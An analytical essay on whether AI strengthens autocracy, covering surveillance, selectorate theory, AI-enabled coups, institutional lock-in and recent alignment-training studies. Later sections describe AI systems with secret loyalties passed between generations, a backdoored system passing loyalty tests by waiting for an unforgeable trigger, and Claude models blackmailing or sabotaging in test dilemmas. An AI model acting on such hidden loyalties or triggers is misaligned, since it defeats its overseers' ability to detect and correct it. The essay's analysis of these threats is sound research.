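Much of the power of surveillance comes from people's belief that it works. Citizens who think the state can see everything will censor themselves even when nobody is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking at them. A visible failure can damage that belief for many people at once. A ruler who has mistaken citizens' silence for contentment may then have very little warning, so low unrest is not by itself evidence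 of a low exit hazard.

### China in 2022 and Iran in 2026

China's pandemic controls applied a threshold system to everyday life through a health code on each person's phone. The code was green, yellow or red, and a red code could confine its holder to home. Many people received red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. During a 2022 banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest.

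That October, banners on a bridge in Beijing attacked the surveillance state and its "dictator". In November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without giving censors any words to ban. On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of the controls since the pandemic began, while police detained some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such abrupt swings "threshold whiplash", and argue that a system designed to identify individuals could not contain a crowd with a shared grievance.

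The protests contributed to a change of policy, but the regime survived. Its leaders dropped a set of rules that had become expensive and kept every power that mattered for their own position. In a count of regime exits, 2022 looks the same as any other year in which the regime survived.

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the China Dissent Monitor, which records public protests, as finding that incidents in China have kept rising even as digital control has deepened. This is compatible with Beraja and colleagues' results, because AI could prevent a good share of the unrest that would otherwise occur while unpaid wages, land seizures and pollution give people more to protest about. The rising count may also partly reflect better recording, and wage disputes are usually not attempts to change who governs.

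Iran's government faced a far more serious challenge. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, it installed AI cameras to identify women who broke the compulsory dress code, but many women kept breaking it. The Insider reports that Russia helped an Iranian mobile operator develop a system for intercepting communications, and that Russian facial-recognition software has appeared in Iran. Millions of people still took to the streets in all 31 provinces in January 2026, in the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. The regime put the protests down by mass killing. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, it used live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

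Surveillance did not prevent the uprising, and the regime survived because it had enough armed men willing to shoot. East Germany had one of the densest spy networks in history, yet its government fell in 1989 without such a massacre. In both countries, surveillance mattered less than armed force once the crowds had gathered. Surveillance may matter again afterwards, when police track down participants, because AI is good at identifying known people.

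These cases give a one-sided picture, because only the uprisings that surveillance failed to prevent are visible. Dragu and Lupu argue that, in general, research on protest movements will underestimate how much technology helps governments if it covers only oppositions that managed to mobilise, since the technology's main effect may be to stop other oppositions from forming. Iran's experience therefore shows that today's surveillance does not reliably prevent uprisings, but it cannot show how many uprisings surveillance has prevented elsewhere.

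### Countries that are still autocratising

Established autocracies may gain less from AI surveillance than governments that are still moving towards autocracy. Carrozza and colleagues point out that China spent decades building a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations before adding digital tools to it. Other governments can now buy ready-made systems that would once have taken them decades to develop. Interested buyers include Myanmar's military junta, as well as the democratic or partly democratic governments of Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. Carrozza and colleagues conclude that in countries still becoming autocratic, AI probably helps governments more than it hinders them.

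This is an informed judgement, not a measured effect. Imported systems may also disappoint their buyers. A government that buys cameras and software does not get China's network of local officials with them, and in Beraja and colleagues' data, cameras without AI did not reduce unrest.

Even a modest effect could matter a great deal early in autocratisation, though, because the country often still has opposition parties, journalists and independent judges who could help reverse the process. A leader who can read their messages and track their meetings has a better chance of stopping them before the next election. An autocracy that destroyed its opposition long ago has less to gain from the same surveillance.

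The equipment may also outlast the leader who bought it. Carrozza and colleagues note that once a government has connected facial recognition to a national identity database, it is difficult for any government to remove. A democratic successor may keep the system because it finds it useful against crime. Many democratic turnarounds do not last, so the next aspiring autocrat could take over a working surveillance system.

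## Whether AI could free rulers from depending on other people

Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats with excellent surveillance still rely on henchmen, who can shirk, defect or disobey. A camera can identify a protester, for example, but somebody still has to make the arrest. If AI could do the henchmen's work too, coups, elections and uprisings would all threaten a ruler less, because each depends on people the ruler needs.

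### Why no ruler has governed alone

A ruling coalition consists of the people whose active cooperation a ruler needs to stay in power. In a military dictatorship this may be a few dozen commanders, and in a democracy it is about half the voters. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and several colleagues based a theory of politics on the size of this coalition relative to the selectorate, the larger group from which a ruler could recruit coalition members.

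In a simplified version of the model, a state has revenue *R*, and the ruler needs *W* supporters from a selectorate of *S* people. A challenger can promise to divide all the revenue among *W* supporters, giving each *R*/*W*. If the challenger will pick them at random from the selectorate, each of the ruler's current supporters has only a *W*/*S* chance of being chosen. The offer is therefore worth *R*/*S* to each of them on average, and the ruler can keep them by paying each slightly more than that, or about *R* × *W*/*S* in total. A ruler who needs 1,000 supporters from a pool of 100,000 pays them about 1% of the revenue and can spend the rest on anything.

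In this model, a ruler can pay supporters little if they are easy to replace, but still has to pay them something. *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argued that leaders who could automate their police and militias might not have to. They could cheaply oppress the supporters they now have to reward, and would have a serious incentive to develop the technology.

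Competent subordinates are dangerous to a ruler, because a general who can win a war can also stage a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to choose loyalty over competence, and Hannah Arendt called the people they appointed "crackpots and fools". According to the political scientist Seva Gunitsky in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the resulting state governs badly and cannot handle crises. Political scientists call this dilemma the loyalty-competence trade-off.

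Suppose a mediocre but loyal general leaves a regime with a 4% yearly risk of losing a war and a 1% risk of a coup. A brilliant general would cut the risk of defeat to 1% but raise the risk of a coup to 5%. The combined risk would be about 6% instead of about 5%, so a ruler who cares only about survival picks the mediocre general. An AI commander as good as the brilliant general and no more dangerous to the ruler than the loyal one would cut the combined risk to about 2% and raise the regime's average life from 20 years to 50.

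Repression can make the trade-off worse. A ruler who has jailed and killed many people has more to fear from losing power, and so puts even more weight on loyalty when choosing officials. Those officials give worse advice or none at all.

People outside the ruling coalition also have leverage, as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) draws on research arguing that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up some wealth and power to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and their factories. They also needed skilled and healthy workers, so they had a selfish reason to support public schools and healthcare. Even feudal lords, who specialised in violence, depended on other people to grow their food.

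### Oil as a partial test

Oil-rich states offer the closest evidence of what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. He proposed three reasons. Governments with oil money can tax people lightly and spend generously, which weakens demands for a say in how they rule. They can also afford larger security forces. Finally, oil wealth does not move people into industrial and service jobs, which he argued make them better able to organise.

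Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil. In their 2011 paper, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, they followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that countries did not generally become more autocratic as their resource income grew. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined their data and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

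Despite the dispute, it remains fairly plausible that state-controlled revenue can protect an existing autocracy, but there is little reason to expect it to destroy an established democracy. Norway, for example, was democratic before it found oil and has remained so.

Oil also frees a ruler from only one kind of dependence. Oil states still need workers, soldiers and officials. In 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and crippled the exports that paid for the Shah's government, which fell a few months later. No state in Ross's data came close to having machines produce its income, guard its palaces and run its ministries, so the oil research may understate the effect of AI. The data can't show by how much, because people still did nearly all the work in those countries.

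### The case that AI removes the dependence

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the argument most directly. Power is now spread through society to some extent because military force requires personnel, government requires civil servants, and the economy requires a broad workforce. Sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace these people. A head of state might have such systems installed in the army, or use them in government to monitor and target opponents until elections and courts no longer mattered. The new ruler could then replace even the supporters who had helped in the takeover.

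That last step could make a coup's results permanent, because usurpers have always had to reward the people who helped them seize power, and those people could later change sides. Davidson and colleagues are considering AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and robots that fully replace soldiers. They expect armed forces to be cautious about autonomous systems, but think competition could rush them into adopting the systems without adequate safeguards.

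Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion through an economic argument that doesn't require a coup. In earlier waves of automation, people who lost manual work could move into jobs that required more thinking. If AI does that thinking better than people, displaced workers may have no such jobs to move into. Owners of capital would then have no material interest in the health or education of everyone else, or in paying them a basic income. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and acknowledges that no earlier wave of automation ended in mass unemployment.

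In one of his examples, a wealthy family owns a car factory. Today the family sells the cars, spends the profits on food and servants, and pays several kinds of tax. If it switched the factory to making robots, and the robots grew its food and ran its house, the state would have no sales or wages to tax.

Oil made governments rich, but Carvalho expects automation to cut income tax revenue just when more people need welfare payments. The government would then have to make a deal with the AI industry, which would gain considerable influence over public spending. A state that owned its AI systems, or could tax their owners at will, would resemble an oil state that had taken over its oil industry. Otherwise, it would depend on a handful of companies instead of millions of taxpayers.

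Carvalho's argument supports stronger conclusions about what people could demand than about how they would live. Elites might keep sharing without a selfish reason to do so, especially if machines made them so rich that housing and feeding everyone cost a small part of their income. Carvalho doubts it, because elites who no longer work or trade with other people may stop identifying with them. Even if elites did share, people living on their generosity could not strike to prevent its withdrawal, and this loss of leverage bears on whether the concentration of power could be reversed.

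### Engineers and foreign suppliers

Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier replied to this line of thought in an October 2026 article in Foreign Affairs. They accept that AI offers dictators a way out of the loyalty-competence trade-off, either by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them. But both approaches require engineers to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge whether they are doing so honestly. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers the new digital praetorians, after the imperial guard that came to install and depose Roman emperors. An engineer could delay a warning about a mutiny by a few hours, or let a recognition system fail when it was needed, without anyone in the palace knowing why.

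Gunitsky illustrates the problem with four cases. They vary a good deal in how much they support the argument.

China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases to monitor bureaucrats, and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. This is good evidence that officials can resist surveillance while the state still needs them, but weaker evidence that they could resist it once AI can do their jobs, because threatening to stop cooperating would then give them much less leverage.

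Officials' ability to resist can also protect a democracy. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), Maria Nagawa describes bureaucrats who delay, leak information and refuse to cooperate as quiet guardians against would-be autocrats. She warns that AI surveillance could root them out.

Russia is the second case. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government deferred their conscription, exempted their companies from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When it mobilised reservists seven months later, it fully exempted IT workers. Gunitsky argues that a regime has to hold on to all its engineers because it cannot know in advance which ones it will need and cannot quickly train new ones. But Russia also needed programmers for its banks, telephone networks and weapons, so the privileges do not show how much power the few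 people who run its surveillance systems have.

The selectorate model gives another reason to court the whole profession. If a ruler needs 50 engineers and only 60 people in the country can do the work, *W*/*S* is five-sixths, and keeping the engineers loyal would take most of the revenue. If 5,000 people could fill those 50 places, it would take 1%. The model is crude, but it explains why scarce specialists are more dangerous to a ruler than far more numerous ordinary officials.

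The third case is the United Arab Emirates, whose prime minister announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. This is only a plan so far. The country's largest AI project is a data centre in Abu Dhabi that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate. Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI systems themselves, so their rulers will often depend on foreigners who answer to another government.

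In the fourth case, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic, an American AI company, responded by switching the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler whose ministries ran on those models would have lost access overnight. A ruler could prepare for such a loss by keeping a weaker model that anyone can download and run, such as DeepSeek-R1 from China. Foreign control is therefore a stronger check on a ruler who needs the most advanced AI than on one who only needs AI that can do adequate clerical work.

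Depending on foreigners can even appeal to a ruler, because they have less local support for a coup. Byzantine emperors used Scandinavian guards, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor's company to form a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts. The risk comes from the foreigners' home government, so it lasts only as long as there are independent foreign governments.

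A ruler who depended on only a few engineers could still be insecure. If there were five, each with a 1% chance a year of turning against the ruler, and any one of them could succeed alone, the yearly risk would be 4.9%, the same as for the average autocracy since 1946. For the regime to be near-absorbing, with a yearly risk below 0.5%, each engineer's chance would have to be about 0.1%. If success required two of the five to act in the same year, the risk would be about 0.1% a year even with each engineer's chance at 1%. These figures assume that the engineers decide independently, but a purge or a rival's bribe could turn all five at once.

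### A supplier that refused

Companies that supply AI to a state can also refuse to allow certain uses. Anthropic did so in 2026 in a dispute with the US Department of War, the government's current name for the Department of Defense. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

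In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the Department of War to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and the company refused. Hegseth declared on 3 March that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

The courts disagreed about the designation. In August, a federal judge in California found that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one, holding that the Department had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. In Law360's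 *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

A supplier could therefore publicly refuse the government and take it to court, which no engineer in North Korea could do. But the company could withhold only its own product, and the government could punish it for doing so. The company could stop a particular use only if other suppliers also refused the terms it had rejected.

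To help prevent a takeover, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single company can betray them. But having several providers makes each one easier to replace, which gives a provider less leverage if it objects to an abuse. Common rules for all providers would reduce this problem, because a government could not simply switch to a more compliant one.

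Relying on suppliers to refuse is also open to a democratic objection. Company executives are not accountable to voters as an elected government is, and a company that could veto military decisions would itself hold concentrated power. The case for such a veto is strongest when a government is escaping its other constraints, but that is also when the government is most likely to ignore or punish the company.

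### If AI can maintain itself

In their reply, Gunitsky and Schneier assume that AI systems will need human engineers for the foreseeable future. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that these systems would soon be fully autonomous. Much of the work of maintaining an AI system is programming, and AI agents already do a good deal of that. Rulers will therefore likely need fewer engineers, who could become as replaceable as the officials before them.

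The ruler would still have to trust the AI systems. Whoever trained them could have given them a secret loyalty, and Davidson and colleagues warn that one generation of systems could pass such a loyalty on to the next without any human knowing. The ruler might use one system to inspect another, but would then have to trust the system doing the inspecting. Even without sabotage, the systems might pursue goals that their makers did not intend. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of the AI they build into their institutions.

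Hardware is a more tangible constraint. Carvalho notes that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes 92% of the world's most advanced processors, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the equipment for printing them. A ruler whose software maintained itself would still depend on these companies. But chips the ruler already had would keep working for years, and a state that controlled the whole supply chain would not face this constraint.

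So the reply is partly right. Self-maintaining AI would remove the need for a permanent staff of engineers, but the ruler would still be exposed to hidden loyalties, faulty systems and shortages of hardware. These are serious reasons to doubt that a dictator who relied on AI would be secure.

Disloyal engineers and disobedient machines could bring down a ruler, but they are much weaker reasons to expect that the population would regain power. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd give the crowd power, at least for a while, whereas an engineer who sells access to the ruler's systems gives power to the buyer. If a machine stopped obeying, there might be no person in control at all. Control could also keep passing from one insecure ruler to another while everyone else remained permanently excluded. In a Markov chain, a set of states like this, which can't be left once entered, is called a closed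 class.

### What citizens could gain

AI could also give citizens more power over their rulers. The economist Lionel Page, in *AI and democracy* (2026), imagines people using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own past statements. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who investigated political questions with AI became better at telling true information from false, but the gains were about the same as from ordinary internet searches.

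Monitoring politicians' conduct may be a more distinctive use, because it takes so much tedious work. In 2016 activists in Brazil launched Operação Serenata de Amor, whose software, Rosie, searches legislators' expense claims for suspicious payments and publishes the results. Schneier (2026), in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, adds that AI could help more people run for office, make legislators less dependent on lobbyists, and help citizens organise and reach agreement. Schneier gives real examples of all of these, but thinks the overall effect will depend mostly on the economic system in which companies develop and sell AI.

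Most of these benefits depend on institutions that an entrenched autocracy has already disabled. A list of fraudulent expenses threatens a legislator who faces voters or prosecutors, but does little to a dictator who faces neither. AI could still help people in an autocracy document abuses and coordinate, and *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) describes activists who are learning to use it. But people in an autocracy would have to do this under surveillance, and they would still need soldiers or officials to respond.

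Page's hopeful scenario also requires AI agents that serve the people using them, with little central influence from the companies that make them. Cheap models that people can run on their own computers would help, since no company or government could easily bias them or switch them off. Carvalho considers a world in which even human-level AI is that cheap, and finds that the leading AI companies would lose much of their power to coerce. But cheap AI would not restore workers' leverage, because employers and governments could also use it to replace them.

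## The argument that advanced AI could preserve an institution for millions of years

A ruler who replaced people with AI would still depend on systems that might break down, be secretly loyal to someone else or drift from their instructions. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that a determined institution could eventually solve all of these problems. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They think people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

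### What the argument claims

The argument consists of three assertions:

1. People could record very detailed goals and values and keep the record intact indefinitely.
2. With enough investment, they could build institutions run by AGI that would very probably pursue those goals competently and faithfully, until something outside stopped them or the goals themselves called for an end.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years.

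The institution's goal could be to make all future decisions democratically, to enforce a ban on certain weapons, to honour a particular religion, or to do whatever some group of people would have wanted, which is the closest of these to a permanent dictatorship.

All three assertions are about feasibility. Finnveden and colleagues do not argue that anyone will build such an institution, and they allow that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal could never be changed. Nor do they argue that it would be good. It could lock in terrible values, but some stability might be necessary to protect basic rights. They also do not claim that it would be possible as soon as AGI exists, since the right kind of AGI might take longer to develop.

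They are most confident about the first and third assertions. On the second, they know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot list and rule out every possible source of drift. They are also more confident about a million years on Earth than about longer periods, because an institution could survive a million years by stagnating completely. To last a trillion years, it would have to leave Earth and might meet alien civilisations. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long.

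To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution with a constant yearly risk of ending would need that risk to be about one in ten million from all causes combined. That is 50,000 times lower than the 0.5% a year at which a regime becomes near-absorbing. But the risk could be higher at the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution's leaders might first secure it for a few decades, then use that time to secure it for a few centuries, and so on. The yearly risk would then keep falling, and if it fell fast enough, the institution would have a real chance of becoming permanent.

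### Why earlier states did not last

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four things that have destabilised states, and argue that each might matter much less in future. They do not present the list as complete, but use it to argue that the instability of past states is weak evidence about how stable institutions run by AGI would be.

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also force change without invading. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. AGI does little to remove the threat from outsiders directly, and that threat disappears only if there are no rival powers. This is why the third assertion begins with an agreement among most rival powers.

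When leaders age and die, new leaders with new views replace them. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten, but the old religion gradually returned after his death and people demolished many of his monuments. AI systems do not age, and an institution could keep copies of them in so many places that no accident or assassin could destroy them all. AGI might also help doctors to stop human ageing, but it is unclear how much this would matter. Caplan emphasises succession, but an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. Other people could still overthrow a ruler who did not age.

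New technologies have also changed people's values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such changes would stop once a civilisation had invented everything important. Finnveden and colleagues think they might stop mattering sooner, because a powerless group with a new invention would find it very hard to overtake a dominant institution that could produce any number of loyal AI systems. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised. This is a serious gap in the argument, which relies on the same centralisation for stability.

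The last source of instability is rebellion. If AGI did the work of soldiers and officials, rebels would have nobody to win over. Some rebellions succeed even when the state's supporters stay loyal. The institution would rely on overwhelming force and surveillance to stop these, and in the extreme case would assign one AI system to watch each person.

In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, using AI to watch eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's economic output. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the cost would fall below 1% of that output. Computing prices have fallen between sixfold and 300-fold a decade in the past, and at those rates this would take between about 12 and 39 years. Finnveden and colleagues expect much lighter surveillance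 to be enough.

### Keeping the goals intact

Writing preserves only a small part of what its authors thought. People can still read the Bible, but they cannot ask its authors about dilemmas that later technologies created. With AGI, an institution could preserve a whole mind and consult it. The preserved mind might be an emulation (a working digital copy of a human brain) or an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases.

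Either would consist of digital data, which machines can copy exactly and compare. Suppose an institution keeps five copies and trusts whatever most of them contain. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupt in a given year, the chance that at least three do so is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. The table shows how quickly extra copies help, and what happens if there is also a 0.1% chance of a fault that corrupts every copy at once.

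| Copies | Chance that most are corrupt, independent faults only | Chance with a 0.1% shared fault added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 770 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 1,000 |

If all faults were independent and someone repaired the corrupt copies every year, there would be about a 1% chance that a majority of nine copies would ever be corrupt at the same time in a million years. Without repairs, each copy would have a 63% chance of being corrupt after a century.

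Practical error-correcting codes need much less storage than whole copies. A similar method protects calculations. Several machines perform each step, and the most common answer goes into the next step. The number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a trillion-step calculation needs about twice as many machines per step as a million-step one.

The last column of the table shows that with a shared fault, no number of copies can bring the risk below one in a thousand. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that errors are independent only on a small scale, since a meteor that hits a computer damages everything on it. They would spread copies around the world, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Distance protects against meteors and earthquakes, but not against a flaw in software that every site runs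 or a malicious update that every site installs. Error correction will also preserve any mistake in the original record.

### Whether a mind's goals would stay fixed

An institution would first have to give its AI systems the goals it intends, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. The systems would need to be only about as capable as people. A dominant institution could ban rival AI, so its own systems would not need to be fast or cheap. Its founders might also accept AI systems that mostly shared their values, since the alternative is to hand power to successive generations of people who might share them even less.

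An AI system's goals could change as it learned. Error correction prevents accidental changes to data, but not changes that come from processing new information as the designers intended. If the goals were stored in a separate file, the institution could protect that file and let everything else change. Human values, however, seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking spread throughout the mind. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise describes organisms in general as having no separate module that contains their values.

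A goal can also change because the concepts in it change. An AI system ordered to protect all living people might come to regard brain emulations as people, or stop regarding them as people. It would then protect a different population, even though the wording of its orders had stayed the same.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that individual systems might drift and propose ways for the institution to contain the drift. One is to reset the systems often. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of drifting each year. Over a thousand years without a reset, it has a 63% chance of drifting. If the institution restores the original every night, the chance of drift on any given day is about one in 365,000, and any drift lasts less than a day.

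A reset also erases what the system has learned, so somebody has to brief the restored copy on any new situation, and the briefing could influence its decision. The proposed remedy is to brief several copies in different ways and have them debate. Other systems that had seen less of the new information could supervise, and a majority vote could cancel out random drift. But voting doesn't help if the same argument misleads every copy.

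As a last resort, the institution could keep its systems away from such arguments, even if that meant ending all progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues concede that institutions that kept thinking about ethics might all reach similar conclusions, whatever values they started with. In that case, only institutions that refused to pursue some lines of thought could lock in different values. Refusing might be a small sacrifice for a would-be dictator, but it would be harder for founders who wanted their institution to be wise as well as loyal.

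An institution's commitments could also drift when it replaces old AI systems with better ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how AI could make a state's promises credible, describes a possible safeguard. Each AI system would refuse to help build a successor unless the successor had the same commitments, including this one. Even if each handover succeeded 99.9% of the time, the commitments would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand handovers. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that steering AI across many generations would presumably be harder than steering a single system. The safeguard would also deliberately suppress people's ability to change an AI system's goals, an ability that many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents. An institution could avoid handovers by never upgrading, but its technology would then stop advancing.

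### Unforeseen cases, second thoughts and factions

Founders cannot anticipate every situation. Suppose they order that all decisions be democratic, and a century later one citizen makes a million copies of her mind. The order does not settle whether each copy gets a vote. Finnveden and colleagues would ask the preserved minds. They would answer, but if the founders had never thought about copied voters, the answer would be a new decision rather than a record of what the founders had meant.

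The founders may also change their minds. If they keep the authority to amend the goal, the institution is stable against everything except their own decisions. Gorbachev, for example, had the authority to reform the Soviet system, and his reforms ended it. Giving up that authority would leave the founders unable to correct mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that founders could postpone the choice by making society stable in other ways and fixing its values gradually, perhaps over hundreds of years, as they became more confident. This makes lock-in more attractive to cautious founders, but it also means they can still avoid it while they remain undecided.

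Copies of a loyal mind could also turn against one another. People care especially about their own happiness, so two emulations of the same person would have competing interests as soon as they began to run. Finnveden and colleagues therefore prefer newly designed AI systems that all share one goal. If branches of the institution developed different habits, for example in distant solar systems, they would settle disputes by a procedure preserved from the beginning. This should reduce conflict, though the branches might disagree about how to apply it.

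The institution could test AI systems for disloyalty by placing them in simulated crises and observing what they did. A disloyal system could pass every test by waiting for a signal that the testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising AI systems whenever they receive such an unprecedented input, and reading their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Their case for detecting secret loyalties therefore depends heavily on how well anyone can read those computations.

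Any of these failures could ruin the founders' plan without giving ordinary people any influence. The objections therefore weaken the claim that AGI could preserve particular values much more than the claim that it could permanently exclude most people from power. Drift could still help ordinary people if it led the institution to restore elections or divided it so badly that it lost control.

### Shocks

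Ord estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 a century. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of avoiding one for a million years. An institution would therefore have to be hardier than human civilisation is now to have a good chance of lasting that long.

Finnveden and colleagues give plausible reasons to think that natural disasters could threaten an AI-run institution less than they threaten humanity. AI systems do not catch diseases. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten people everywhere mainly because the dust blocks sunlight for years and kills crops, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy. If these advantages cut the risk to a tenth of Ord's estimate of natural extinction risk, the chance of surviving a million years would rise to about 90%, not counting other dangers.

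Shocks from new ideas and technologies are harder to assess. An institution that avoided anything that could change its values might fall into a rigidity trap, in which tight control leaves a system unable to adapt. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raises the related objection that an agent obsessed with a single goal can succeed only in a narrow niche, and that an intelligence needs many values to cope with an unpredictable world.

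This is a good objection to the idea that a machine with one simple goal would outcompete everything else, but it is less damaging to Finnveden and colleagues' argument. The goals they describe can be as complicated as a human mind, the institution could change its methods while keeping those goals, and without rivals it could survive despite being inefficient.

Sometimes, though, an institution can adapt only by giving up part of its goal. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of an institution that aims to stay in power, obey its population and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new technology led people to want a different system, the institution would have to give up one of these aims. A dictatorship that valued only its own power would not face this conflict, so it might be easier to preserve than a more humane institution.

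An institution might be most likely to fail early on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. An institution founded at the start of that decade would face the surprises this progress brought before its designers had much experience of keeping it stable. It could avoid them by halting progress, but only if it already controlled everyone capable of continuing it.

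### What current models show

Finnveden and colleagues wrote in October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI companies have since gained much experience training models to hold particular values, with mixed results.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where a model acting as an agent could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI system behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%, and with more examples to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so the models had probably learned something quite narrow.

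A different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked much better. It contained only one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like examples, yet it also cut misbehaviour to about 1%, and the model did better in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI systems. In one experiment this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution training lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its responses.

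These results show that a value developers teach a model in one setting can sometimes guide its behaviour in a very different one, as an AGI-run institution would require. But the values were not fully consistent. Models misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They also gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, and further training did not eliminate the difference.

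Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less favourable overall assessment. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies how models work internally, finds that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who reported the most successful of many methods and found that the most obvious one hardly generalised. Some training generalises well, but developers often have to experiment to find out which kind does.

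Results from elsewhere are also mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents that depict AI systems as aligned or misaligned. The effects tended to disappear after further training in reasoning, whereas the benefits of Anthropic's documents persisted through reinforcement learning. In another OpenAI project, rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction improved its behaviour on a wide range of tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this on one openly available model but found much weaker effects on others.

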